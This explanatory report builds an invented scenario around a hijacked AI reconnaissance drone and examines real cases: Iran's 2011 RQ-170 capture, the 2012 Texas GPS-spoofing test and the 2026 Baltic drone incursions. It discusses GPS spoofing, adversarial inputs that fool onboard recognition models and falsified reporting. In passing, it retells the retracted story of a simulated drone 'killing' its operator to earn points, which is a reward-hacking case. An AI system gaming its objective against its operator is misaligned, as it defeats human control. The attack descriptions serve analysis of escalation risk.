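# A hijacked AI reconnaissance drone: false intelligence and the risk of escalation

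## The scenario and the path from a drone's sensor to a commander

A reconnaissance drone is an uncrewed aircraft that collects images, radio signals or positions for military use. Software now does much of the observation. In July 2026 the Australian Department of Defence (2026) described an exercise in which an army drone, the Vector AI, used AI-enhanced software to detect and track objects, enabling drone and artillery strikes. The unit that flew it would normally have sent soldiers forward to look. Using the drone spares those soldiers the risk, but it can also mean that nobody has seen the target directly before the artillery fires.

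Hijacking such a drone means interfering with it so that it serves the attacker. If an army trusts what its drones report, an attacker who hijacks one small drone might mislead the whole army, which during a crisis may then start something that neither government wanted. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, meaning that a conflict intensifies through acts whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw or intended. Kunertova (2026), in the Atlantic Council think tank's report *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, uses a definition of escalation under which the conflict must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant.

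In the scenario, two invented states, Ardovia and Belmark, have massed troops along a disputed border, and neither wants a war. Ardovia watches the border with drones whose software identifies military vehicles. Belmark's military intelligence hacks one of the drones, and that evening it falsely reports a column of rocket launchers moving within range of an Ardovian town. Belmark's officers only want Ardovia to move its guns and reveal their positions. But the Ardovian commander, with minutes to decide, orders artillery fire on the reported coordinates, and the shells kill a group of Belmark's border guards. People in Belmark see an unprovoked attack. Ardovia's government cannot tell whether the drone was hacked, its software failed, or the launchers were real and drove off in time. Belmark shells an Ardovian battery in return.

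### From sensor to commander

NATO's *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2025) names three groups on the path of a report: the assets that collect information, the analysts who interpret it and the decision-makers who use it. The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine note *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) divides the work into more stages and warns that they need not follow a fixed sequence. Processing can happen inside the sensor, elsewhere on the aircraft, at the ground station or outside the theater of operations. The seven stages below are therefore a simplification, though most reports pass through something like them.

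A camera, radar or radio receiver on the drone records the scene, and a navigation receiver records the drone's position. Software needs both to put a tank on a map, because it calculates the tank's coordinates from the drone's position and the direction the camera points. AI can help determine the drone's position. Kunertova notes that when satellite navigation fails, some drones find their position by comparing the live camera view with stored satellite images.

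That navigation signal is open to two kinds of interference. Jamming drowns it in noise, so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends a counterfeit that the receiver accepts as genuine. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and ICAO (2026), the United Nations body for civil aviation, draw the line in the same place: a jammed aircraft has no satellite position, while a spoofed one has a false position. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes a 2024 working group on why this is possible at all. Satellite signals are very weak when they arrive, a counterfeit overpowers them easily, and the receiver then shares the false position with the aircraft's other systems. (These descriptions concern civil aircraft. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are harder to counterfeit, but many small drones carry civilian parts.)

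Jamming usually alerts the people downstream, because the position goes missing or a warning appears on the console. But a spoofed position looks like any other, so an analyst can correctly identify a real tank in the video and still have the wrong coordinates for it.

The drone's onboard recognition software then processes what the camera records. A classification model, trained on labeled pictures, assigns each image to a category it has learned, such as truck, tank or rocket launcher, usually with a score for how well the image fits. The model has to be small to run on a small drone. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets, so that the software runs on cheap chips and engineers can retrain it quickly as the battlefield changes. Lafontaine's *C5ISR Center research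 connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes a US Army trial in which a small drone launched itself, flew to the area of interest, searched it and passed the targets it detected to a shared map, with no further human input. The Army had not yet fielded the system at that date.

A wrong label can come from poor training or from an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make the model misclassify it. A false detection appears on the screen as an ordinary symbol, perhaps with a picture that a person may check and disagree with. When the model misses an object, the screen shows empty ground, and nothing on it prompts anyone to look again.

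The data link then carries the result down and the operator's commands up. A university textbook chapter, *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, describes it as the pathway between aircraft, ground station and operator. To save bandwidth, the onboard AI filters the sensor data and sends what it rates as most relevant. When bandwidth is limited, people on the ground may receive only a label and a small image, while the footage that would expose a mistake stays on the aircraft. If an enemy jams the link, the picture freezes or goes dark and the crew know that something is wrong, but counterfeit data that passes the receiver's checks looks like a normal feed from a quiet patrol.

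At the ground station, a crew flies the aircraft and watches what it sends. Software can track objects from frame to frame and plot them on a map, and the crew or the software begins to interpret what the images show. In the British doctrine's example, what was first identified only as a tank is now described as a tank advancing on friendly forces, with them in range. An attacker inside the station could alter both the commands sent to the aircraft and the pictures on the screens. From this point on, a false report also carries the name of the drone's unit and looks like the crew's judgment to everyone higher in the chain of command.

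Data fusion combines reports from many sensors and databases into one picture for commanders. UK Ministry of Defence doctrine distinguishes it from correlation, which uses several collectors to raise confidence that a thing is there. Correlation should expose a lone false report, because a second sensor would look at the same spot and find nothing. But a second sensor is often unavailable, and the first limitation on reconnaissance listed in the doctrine is that there may not be enough of it. The Ministry also warns against circular reporting, in which one report travels by two routes and seems to confirm itself.

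AI is used especially heavily at this stage. In a 2020 article for The Forge, an Australian defense journal, Jacob Simpson described a planned type of system in which separate models read images, text and signals, another model merges their outputs into one picture, and further models predict the enemy's next move and recommend a response. An error at one step then carries into every later step. Platforms that fuse data for commanders, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, are already in service. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) repeats the old rule that these platforms are only as good as their inputs. The fused map marks Belmark's nonexistent launchers with the same kind of symbol as everything else.

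The analyst may sit on another continent. The US Air Force's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025) describes a global network for analyzing reconnaissance data, whose sites include Langley in Virginia, Osan in South Korea and Ramstein in Germany. Under British doctrine, machines are expected to flag unusual patterns for such analysts and make simple predictions, such as when a moving target will come within weapons range. A good forgery shows something the analyst already half expects to see, such as launchers near the border during a border crisis.

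In the older division of work among analysts, specialists in one type of sensor examine its data first and write a report, which an all-source analyst then combines with others. For many tasks, the UK Ministry of Defence prefers to send lightly processed data from every source straight to multi-source analysts. This should reveal contradictions between sources sooner, but it bypasses the specialist who knows one camera well and might have noticed something odd in the picture.

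The commander receives the shortest version of the drone's information. NATO tested a path of this kind in June 2012, in trials that NDU Press (2014) described. A small Raven drone flew below the clouds to an air-defense site, its images went to an intelligence center, analysts turned them into precise coordinates, and the coordinates went to a fighter aircraft. By the last step, an image that someone could question had been reduced to numbers. AI may add a ranked list of responses, and Kunertova points out that such tools highlight some options and obscure others. A false input then looks like a recommendation, and the commander is more likely to accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

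British doctrine allows some data to go straight to a commander or a firing unit without passing through other staff first, an arrangement called direct support to operations. Threat warnings are sent this way because they are urgent, and the false report in the scenario is a threat warning. The doctrine does require that staff be able to trace every report back to its source. This guards well against copying errors and rumor but less well against a hijacker, because the source is the drone itself, and its records may match the false report.

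### Three forms of hijacking and four kinds of harm

Deceiving an enemy's scouts is much older than AI. The same British doctrine lists camouflage, concealment and efforts to mislead sensors and analysts among the ordinary things an adversary does. A dummy tank deceives a drone that is working properly, whereas a hijacker makes the drone itself send false information, which the commander receives from a source his own side owns and trusts.

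Hijacking takes one of three forms:

- Diversion sends the drone off course by deceiving its navigation. The attacker does not control the aircraft, which goes on following its own instructions from a position it has wrong.
- Takeover gives the attacker command of the drone or of the station that controls it.
- Falsified reporting makes the drone, its AI or its data link report something untrue while it appears to work normally.

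The forms can overlap, since a single spoofed signal may push an aircraft off its route and also shift the reported position of every object it detects. They differ most in how soon the owner notices. A crew that has lost command of its aircraft will probably find out within minutes, and a diverted drone appears in the wrong place. Falsified reporting gives no such sign, so it fits the scenario best and is likely to have the least public evidence.

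The harm also takes three forms. The drone may report a threat that is not there, as in Ardovia's case, and so push its owner to act. It may hide a real threat, so that its owner does nothing and is then surprised. RAND, the US research organization, built a study around this possibility, in which an attacker forces the US Defense Department's recognition systems to miss what is in front of them. Or the drone may report a real object in the wrong place. This may be the hardest to catch by eye, because the image is genuine and the object is correctly labeled.

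Finally, the drone may endanger its own side even if it is unarmed. It can crash among its own troops, give away their position, or cross a border and provoke the neighboring country. In a 2025 article for The Forge, Shaza Arif adds that corrupted data can lead forces to fire on their own people, and describes the wider danger as escalation by "maliciously injected error".

Kunertova argues that military AI brings no vulnerability fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change once armed forces depend on it. The reporting path mostly supports her. Spoofing, forged messages and overconfident staffs all predate recognition software. The software makes reporting faster and leaves fewer people looking at the raw picture. Simpson, who was advising the Australian military on how to deceive an enemy's system, thought a single successful deception might also permanently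 damage the enemy's trust in that system, so that staff second-guess its true reports as well.

### Six steps

For the scenario to happen, six things have to follow one another. Each has a real incident or an experiment that tests it.

| Step | What has to happen | Case or experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Belmark interferes with the drone, its signals or its ground station | Iran's capture of an American stealth drone in 2011; Ukrainian drones sent off course into NATO countries in 2026 |
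| Falsehood | The drone or its data yields something untrue but credible | Tests of military image recognition; false warship positions in public tracking data, 2020 to 2021 |
| Belief | Analysts and the commander accept it | Experiments on trust in AI-based intelligence |
| Action | Ardovia fires, or moves forces, because of it | Errors in the Iran war of 2026, which needed no hijacker |
| Blame | Each government decides who caused the harm, and whether deliberately | The Ukrainian drones of 2026 |
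| Response | The injured state retaliates or holds back | War games on drones, hacking and AI advisers |

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its six steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. If each step had a 50% chance, the sequence would be completed about once in 64 attempts. At 80% per step, it would be completed about once in four. These figures are only illustrative, and the true ones surely differ between steps and between armies. Still, a safeguard that makes any one step very unlikely makes the whole sequence very unlikely, even if the other five steps stay easy.

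Belief, action, blame and response can also follow from an accidental error. This makes the fifth step, which specialists call attribution, especially hard. Kunertova warns that as AI-enabled systems grow more complex, foreign interference becomes difficult to distinguish from ordinary failure. Ardovia might mistake its own software's error for a hack, or the reverse.

No public case is known to contain all six steps. The story people most readily mistake for one has no hijacker and concerns a badly chosen training goal. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defense missiles and "killed" the operator who kept telling it to stop. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reported that Hamilton soon said he "mis-spoke"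 and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation.

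## The American stealth drone that Iran captured in 2011

In December 2011 Iran announced that its forces had brought down an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that Lockheed Martin designed to spy on well-defended countries. Four days later Iranian state television showed soldiers examining the aircraft, which looked almost intact. Iran says its electronic warfare specialists hijacked the drone, while American officials blame a malfunction. The dispute concerns only access, the first of the scenario's six steps, because Iran does not claim to have used the drone to feed the CIA false intelligence.

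There is very little official information about the RQ-170. According to The War Zone's *This U.S. Army Manual Has New Official Details About the RQ-170 Sentinel*, the largest official source for more than six years was a 100-word Air Force fact sheet. That fact sheet, Air Combat Command's *RQ-170 Sentinel*, gives the drone's mission as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance in "highly-contested environments" and names Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as the base crews fly it from.

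The journalist Michael Hastings gives the fullest account of the drone's last flight in *The Rise of the Killer Drones* (2012). The drone took off from Shindand in western Afghanistan and followed a preprogrammed route while pilots in Nevada supervised. One of its three data streams began sending inaccurate information, and soon afterward the signal vanished. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) dates the loss of contact to November 29, five days before Iran's announcement.

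Both governments later changed their first accounts. On December 4, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan said the aircraft might be an unarmed American drone whose operators had lost control of it over western Afghanistan, according to ISAF Joint Command's *ISAF releases statement on missing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2011). Within two days, officials were saying privately that it had been on a CIA mission, as Martinez (2011) reported in *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*. Shane and Sanger (2011), in *Drone Crash in Iran Reveals Secret U.S. Surveillance Effort*, connected the flight to surveillance of suspected nuclear sites. President Obama confirmed on December 12 that Iran had an American drone. According to early Iranian reports, the military shot the drone down; other reports credited an electronic warfare unit.

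### The engineer's claim

The detailed version of Iran's story appeared in mid-December in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. An unnamed engineer, who said he was working on the captured aircraft, claimed that Iranian specialists first jammed the radio link between the drone and its operators, which forced it onto autopilot. He said they then spoofed GPS, the American satellite navigation system, so that the drone landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. The specialists had picked a landing site at almost the same altitude as the base, but an error of a few meters damaged the drone's underside. He said this was why Iran covered the underside with banners on television.

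The engineer said his colleagues did all this "without having to crack the remote-control signals and communications". He was therefore describing a diversion rather than a takeover. The distinction matters because a diversion doesn't require breaking into the encrypted command channel, which is presumably the best-protected part of the system.

Some outside experts thought the idea feasible. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the newspaper that it was "certainly possible" to divert a drone by manipulating its GPS, though not easy. Two months earlier, Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, in *On the requirements for successful GPS spoofing attacks*, had analyzed the conditions for deceiving both civilian and military receivers. WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), which interviewed the GPS researcher Todd Humphreys, judged the claim not implausible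 but "way harder" than Iran made it sound. In September 2011 a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards had told an Iranian news agency about a project "one step ahead of jamming", which would feed false information to enemy missiles and drones. His statement shows that Iran wanted this capability and may have been preparing to use it, but not that the project worked.

### Objections to the claim

An attacker has to find a drone before spoofing it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, Dennis Gormley, a drone expert at the University of Pittsburgh, called this the weak point of the story, because Iran's air defenses were not good enough to see so small a stealth aircraft. But a drone can also be found without radar. Ty Rogoway's website Aviation Intel pointed out that Iran had just acquired a Russian system that might pick up the drone's own radio signals, though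 Hastings reports that the RQ-170 transmits only intermittently to make this difficult. Stealth aircraft also become easier to find when they repeat their routes, which is how Serbian forces shot down an American F-117. Iran may have found the drone in some such way, so Gormley's objection is probably not decisive.

The encryption of military GPS signals is a more serious problem. In a statement that the U.S. House of Representatives printed with a July 2012 hearing, the drone industry's trade association said that the Pentagon had required this kind of protection in all newly acquired drones since October 2006. Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general, dismissed the idea that Iran had beaten this protection as "just Buck Rogers stuff". The engineer said that the protected coordinates had been no harder to crack than some Google security certificates, but that comparison contains no details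 an outsider could check.

Experts have suggested two ways Iran might have got around the encryption. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" but report other experts' conjecture that Iran could have jammed the military GPS signals and counterfeited the civilian ones, if the drone was designed to fall back on civilian GPS whenever it lost the military signals. James Lewis of the think tank CSIS suggested instead that Iran, with Russian help, might have found a flaw in how the drone's designers had applied the encryption. Either idea would explain how the engineer's story could be true, but each depends on a design detail that the United States has never published.

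Published accounts disagree about what an RQ-170 does when it loses contact with its operators. International Business Times reported that the drone should have flown home automatically, and that officials suspected a malfunction largely because it did not. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) says the drone circles until contact returns or the fuel runs out, since a local crew normally handles the landing. In *Open Source Analysis of the RQ-170 Stealth Sentinel Loss to Iran*, Carr (2011) quoted a third account, in which the drone has an automatic system for landing safely after losing contact. The engineer's story requires an automatic landing, so it lacks a step if the drone only circles.

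However, the officials' argument from the drone's failure to return is weak, because a drone would fail to return whether its navigation system had broken or had accepted a false position.

The landing is hard to explain. As The Aviationist pointed out, a matching altitude is not enough to land an aircraft safely, because the autopilot also needs the right runway heading and a clear approach. The engineer added that his team had chosen a place with either the same latitude or the same longitude as the Afghan base. Yet Iran said it captured the drone near Kashmar, which is well northwest of both Shindand and Kandahar, the two Afghan bases usually linked to the aircraft, so neither coordinate matches. The engineer's claim may have been mistranslated, but as reported it is wrong, and it is one of the few details in his account that anyone can check on a map.

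Finally, a military drone would normally have backup navigation. An inertial system works out position from the aircraft's own movements and uses no outside signal that an attacker could fake. Its errors grow with time, so designers usually combine it with GPS, and a large disagreement between the two can reveal spoofing. In The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011), the site's founder, David Cenciotti, found it hard to believe that America's most secret drone relied on GPS alone when even some guided bombs did not. He still thought that Iran had jammed the link and perhaps pushed the drone off course while it circled, but he supposed that it then ran out of fuel and came down by itself, in which case Iran would have captured it partly by luck.

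### The malfunction and the state of the aircraft

The American account has gaps too. A Pentagon spokesman, John Kirby, said in ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011) that there was no indication of hostile activity of any kind. Government Executive reported that officials suspected a problem with the navigation system and saw no evidence of hacking, but added that it was "not clear how they would know that".

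The CIA then reviewed the incident for ten weeks. According to Fox News, investigators thought that one of the three data streams had sent the operator bad information, and a leading question was whether this had caused the operator to land the drone by mistake. A congressional official familiar with the review was emphatic that the cause was "a U.S. technical problem" and not Iranian interference, but the investigators could not reproduce the fault. The official also said that the data "was not lining up", which is roughly what either a failing sensor or a spoofed one would produce. The CIA may have had good private reasons for favoring one explanation, but it hasn't published any.

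If the review's leading theory is right, the drone gave its crew false information and the crew acted on it, with no hijacker involved. The incident would then resemble the scenario more closely than it does in Iran's version.

The condition of the aircraft proves less than people on both sides have claimed. The television pictures showed scuff marks and a dent in the left wing, with the landing gear hidden. This practically rules out a missile and makes a steep crash very unlikely. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2011), in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, thought that a simple malfunction made little sense given the pictures. Dan Goure, a defense analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?* (2011), suggested either an electronic attack or "a glitch in the command-and-control system". An operator's mistaken landing, a long glide onto flat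 ground, and the landing the engineer described, a few meters off in altitude, would all leave much the same damage. Most of the American experts whom the newspaper consulted favored the glide, and took the hidden landing gear as a sign of it.

The fact that Iran reached the wreck first also does not show that Iran brought the drone down. Flight planners choose a route that turns the drone's stealthiest sides toward known radars, so a drone that strays from the route and loses height becomes easier to detect. Iran could therefore have detected the drone when it was already failing.

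A fault is the more likely explanation, mainly because the engineer's version requires several difficult steps to have worked on one flight. Jack Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, also doubted the story, but he thought it drew attention to the fact that American drones had seemed so powerful partly because they had not yet faced opponents who were good at hacking.

### The Texas test of 2012

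In June 2012, Humphreys and his colleagues at the University of Texas tested the part of the claim that civilians could test. At the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, they tried to spoof a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was the university's own unmodified helicopter drone, which weighed about ten pounds and was of a type that police forces used. It hovered low over the desert while the team transmitted counterfeit civilian GPS signals from a hilltop about 600 meters away.

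Shepard and colleagues report that the deception worked immediately. The counterfeit signals made the drone's receiver register a false climb, and the autopilot descended to correct for it. A safety pilot stood by to prevent a crash. Over several trials, the team briefly pushed the drone in all three dimensions. The autopilot was responding properly to a wrong position, and nothing in the drone's software had failed and nobody had touched its command link.

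The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* presented this as the first unequivocal demonstration that spoofing could take control of a drone. Inside GNSS's *Spoofs, Proofs & Jamming* also described it as important, but not as new technology, because specialists already knew the method.

The Texas test does not tell us what happened over Iran. The Texas drone used civilian GPS, which at the time had no way to prove that a signal was genuine, whereas the RQ-170 should have been using encrypted GPS. The team also knew exactly where its target was. The industry emphasized this in its statement to Congress, where it described an aircraft hovering close to the ground with minimal safeguards and said that the software had taken four years to develop. The engineer claimed precise control over a fast aircraft, from high altitude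 all the way down to the ground. The Texas researchers themselves wrote that making a drone crash is fairly easy with such equipment but that precise control "certainly" is not.

The test is more worrying than the RQ-170 case for Ardovia's small drones, which may well rely on civilian GPS. But this kind of spoofing falsifies only positions, and could not by itself add rocket launchers to an empty field.

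### Watching a feed and altering it

Two other cases often appear in lists of hacked drones, but the evidence in both shows only that someone watched the drones' video. In Iraq, Iran-backed militants were able to record live video from American Predator drones with cheap, widely available software because the video was unencrypted. The Christian Science Monitor reports that American forces found days' worth of it on captured laptops, and that the US military had known of the weakness since the Bosnian war of the 1990s. Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* dates the discovery to 2008 and estimates that encrypting the whole Predator and Reaper fleet took until 2014.

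Eavesdropping on a drone's video only requires receiving it, but altering it requires making the ground station accept a counterfeit transmission in place of the real one without the crew noticing. Commands to the aircraft travel on a separate channel, as Schneier pointed out at the time. The militants in Iraq could see what the Americans were watching, and perhaps get out of the way, but no public evidence suggests that they altered the video. Similarly, a virus found in the ground stations at Creech in 2011 reportedly recorded the pilots' keystrokes, but no public evidence links it to the loss of the RQ-170.

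In February 2019, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, claimed that seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq had been "brought under our control". He had posed with the captured RQ-170 in 2011. An Iranian news agency published video from a drone's camera as proof. The video shows a surveillance flight, then an emergency landing, then an airstrike that destroys an overturned drone.

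Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, checked the video against satellite images. The coordinates on the screen matched buildings near Haditha in western Iraq, and a crater had appeared at the crash site between June 2016 and August 2017. A reader later narrowed this to one week in July 2016. So the footage was probably genuine, though well over two years old when Iran released it. The drone appeared to be a Gray Eagle, which the US Army usually controls from within the region rather than from Nevada.

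But the investigators found nothing in the video to support the claim that Iran had controlled the drone. If Iran had been flying it, Iran could have crashed it much harder or tried to steer it to friendly territory. The video shows a forced landing, followed by a strike that was almost certainly American or allied, to keep the wreck out of enemy hands. How Iran got the video remains unknown. It may have intercepted the link or broken into a command center, as Hajizadeh said, or it may have obtained a copy from a country that the United States shared intelligence with.

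Watching Ardovia's drone video could still be a useful first step for Belmark. An officer who has seen hours of it knows where the drones patrol and what a normal report looks like, and so what a believable false one should contain. Belmark would then have to get the false report accepted, and neither of these cases shows anyone doing that.

### The aftermath

The United States considered using force over the RQ-170. Government Executive reported plans to send a small special operations team to recover the drone, or to destroy it with a missile, before Iranian troops reached the site. Once the troops arrived, any show of force would have been close to a declaration of war, which was out of proportion to the loss of one drone. Obama instead asked Iran to return the aircraft. His officials did not expect to get it back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Iran to return spy drone*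 (2011). Iran's foreign ministry replied that he should first apologize for violating Iranian airspace, as Mostaghim and Zavis (2011) reported in *Iran rejects U.S. request to return spy drone*.

Iran threatened to attack American bases but instead displayed the drone in a Tehran gymnasium, above an American flag with skulls in place of the stars. By April 2012, Iran said it had extracted the drone's data and was building a copy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012). Israel shot down an alleged copy in February 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-170 Sentinel*.

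It probably helped that the drone was unarmed and that nobody had died. The two stories also suited the two governments. A malfunction gave Washington nothing to avenge, and Tehran, having announced a victory, had little need of another. (In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone with a missile, which left no doubt about who had done it.)

Washington never proved its version in public. The best evidence was the aircraft, and Iran had it. The flight records and an explanation of how the drone navigates when it loses its signals might have helped, but publishing them would have shown Iran how to attack the next one. Kirby would not name the type of aircraft, and Obama declined to discuss classified matters. The first official statement had left out the CIA, so there was less reason to trust later denials. Ardovia might get its drone back, but it would still have to explain a deadly artillery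 strike to an angry neighbor, and much of the evidence that the drone had been hacked would be secret.

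## Ukrainian drones sent off course into NATO countries in 2026

During 2026, Ukrainian military drones repeatedly flew into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, NATO countries that support Ukraine in its war with Russia. Ukraine and the Baltic governments mostly blame Russian electronic interference. This is the closest recent case to the scenario, because Russia appears to have interfered with Ukraine's military drones and sent them into the territory of Ukraine's supporters.

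These incidents differ from the scenario in two important ways. First, *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) describes mostly long-range strike drones flying to refineries and ports inside Russia, not reconnaissance drones, so no commander had to decide whether to believe a false report from them. Second, if the usual explanation is right, the drones were diverted by interference with their satellite navigation, and no public evidence shows that anyone deceived their AI. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether an army would believe a hijacked drone, but a good deal about blame and response, because the governments involved have had to deal with both many times, largely in public.

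### The incidents from March to November

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted nine drone incidents in the Baltic states in 2025 and at least 15 in 2026 by May 21. Several of the 2026 incidents happened in late March, while Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports. On March 23, a drone crashed into a frozen lake in Lithuania. On March 25, another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in northeastern Estonia.

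Just Security's legal analysis, *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, reports that three drones crossed from Russia into Latvia on May 7. One exploded at an oil depot 40 km from the border, damaging empty tanks and starting a small fire. Another crashed in a field, and the third flew back out of Latvia. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones*, which relies on Latvia's public broadcaster, instead reports that two drones came down near the same depot in the city of Rēzekne, on May 7 and May 8. The incursions also did political damage. Latvia's defense minister stepped down on May 10, the governing coalition fell apart, and the prime minister resigned a few days later.

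On May 19, a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia. LRT's *NATO fighter jet stationed in Lithuania shoots down drone in Estonia* (2026) reported that this was the first time a NATO jet had shot down a drone in Baltic airspace. The chair of the Estonian parliament's foreign affairs committee said the drone was Ukrainian and had strayed.

The next day a suspected drone sent people in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, to shelters. The airport closed and members of parliament left the chamber. LRT's *Drones in the sky, lessons on the ground* (2026) gives the route, which was a strange one. The drone came into Latvia from Russia and followed the border, then passed through Belarus and Latvia again before it reached Lithuania. Portuguese jets and Lithuanian helicopters failed to intercept it, and it disappeared from radar near the town of Merkinė. Searchers found nothing. "There's no object,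 so there's nothing to talk about," said General Raimundas Vaikšnoras, Lithuania's chief of defense. Lithuania therefore shut down its capital without being able to establish who owned the drone or where it ended up. (Many of the shelters turned out to be locked.)

Shoot-downs and near misses continued over the summer. French jets destroyed a drone over eastern Latvia on June 8, as LRT's *Lithuania-based French NATO fighter jets shoot down a drone over Latvia* (2026) reported. On September 1, Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its border. When one headed for the city of Narva, Estonia activated its ground-based air defenses and Turkish jets took off. According to Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, that drone turned back toward Russia without crossing the border, but half an hour later another entered southeastern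 Estonia. Nobody fired at either drone.

The longest chase took place on the night of November 11. Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026) traces a drone that probably entered the far south of Lithuania from Belarus, may have crossed briefly into Poland, and then flew north through most of Lithuania. NATO jets identified it near Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, but did not fire because it was over an urban area. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reports that the jets later tried twice to destroy it and failed. One missile missed, and people found pieces of it in the Biržai district. The drone flew on into Latvia. Estonia recorded a drone that night that had already crossed Lithuania and Latvia. If it was the same drone, it flew through at least three NATO countries while fighter jets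 were looking for it.

Early reports differ on the number of drones that night. Lithuanian officials described four, three of which stayed on the Belarusian side of the border. A later Reuters story, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026), reported that at least four strayed into Baltic airspace. Officials also received about ten reports of weather balloons, which led to restrictions on airport landings. Finland restricted air and sea traffic in the eastern Gulf of Finland for a few hours as a precaution.

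Another alert followed in Estonia on November 27, and NATO jets took off again. The Russian outlet Lenta.ru's *Украинские дроны проигнорировали предупреждение Эстонии* (2026) noted that Estonia had recently warned Ukraine about its drones. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reported a full count that Estonia's defense minister, Martin Herem, published in early December. Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times, on only 12 days, and six had fallen in Estonia. Most of the others left within minutes.

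### The transmitters in Kaliningrad

Lithuania has given the most specific figures for the interference. Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of the country's communications regulator, said in May that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three at the start of 2025. He said they could falsify GPS positions up to 450 km away. *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (Sytas, 2026) reports that he did not explain how the range was measured. Moscow has often denied interfering with navigation and calls such accusations a Western smear.

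Livingstone attributes the drones' wrong turns to these transmitters. They may well have caused some of these, but the 450 km range given for Kaliningrad is probably more relevant to civil aviation than to most of the drones. GPS signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them from reaching a distant receiver near the ground. A ground transmitter can reach an airliner at a height of 12 km from about 450 km away, but a drone at 100 meters from only about 40 km, or somewhat more if the antenna stands on a mast or a hill. Strike drones often fly low to avoid radar, and Herem said that Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 meters only intermittently.

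Distance is also a problem for this explanation. The Insider calculates that a 450 km radius around Kaliningrad covers Riga, Warsaw, southern Estonia and all of Lithuania. The Auvere power plant is in northeastern Estonia, more than 500 km from Kaliningrad but only about 50 km from Ust-Luga, a Russian oil port that Ukrainian drones have attacked repeatedly. If interference sent that drone into the chimney, the signals more likely came from equipment near the port.

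Kuliesius also said that interference with phone networks near Kaliningrad spikes during Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia. In Klaipeda, 50 km from the border, the online bus schedules, which rely on GPS tracking, stop working at these times. This suggests that Russia increases the interference when drones are coming. It would do this to protect its ports, but also to push drones into Latvia on purpose, since it can only divert drones in the air.

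### Whether Russia aims the drones

Ukraine says Russia is diverting its drones on purpose. Three days after the explosion at the Latvian depot, Ukraine's foreign minister announced that investigations had proved this, but the announcement included no evidence that outsiders could check. On May 19 a ministry spokesman, Heorhiy Tykhyi, said that "Moscow is doing this deliberately" and apologized to Estonia. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, also used the word "deliberately", according to Newswav's *Europe’s risk from Ukrainian drones*.

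Latvia and Estonia have been more careful about attributing intent. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace* quotes Latvian authorities as saying that the drone shot down on June 8 had entered "as a result of Russian electromagnetic warfare", which could describe either a drone deliberately sent there or one that strayed. Herem listed several possible causes, including human or technical errors in setting the drones' routes, electronic interference, and Russian air defenses physically hitting the drones. He said that there was still no confirmed explanation for the drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia on November 11.

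Russia says the Baltic states give Ukraine an air corridor. *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии* (Николаев, 2026), a Russian state media report, repeats a claim by the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyansky that Estonia provides its airspace for attacks on northwestern Russia. Estonia says it never gave permission. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, told PBS in *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets* that her country provides neither airspace nor ground, and that it has told Ukraine that Latvian airspace is off limits.

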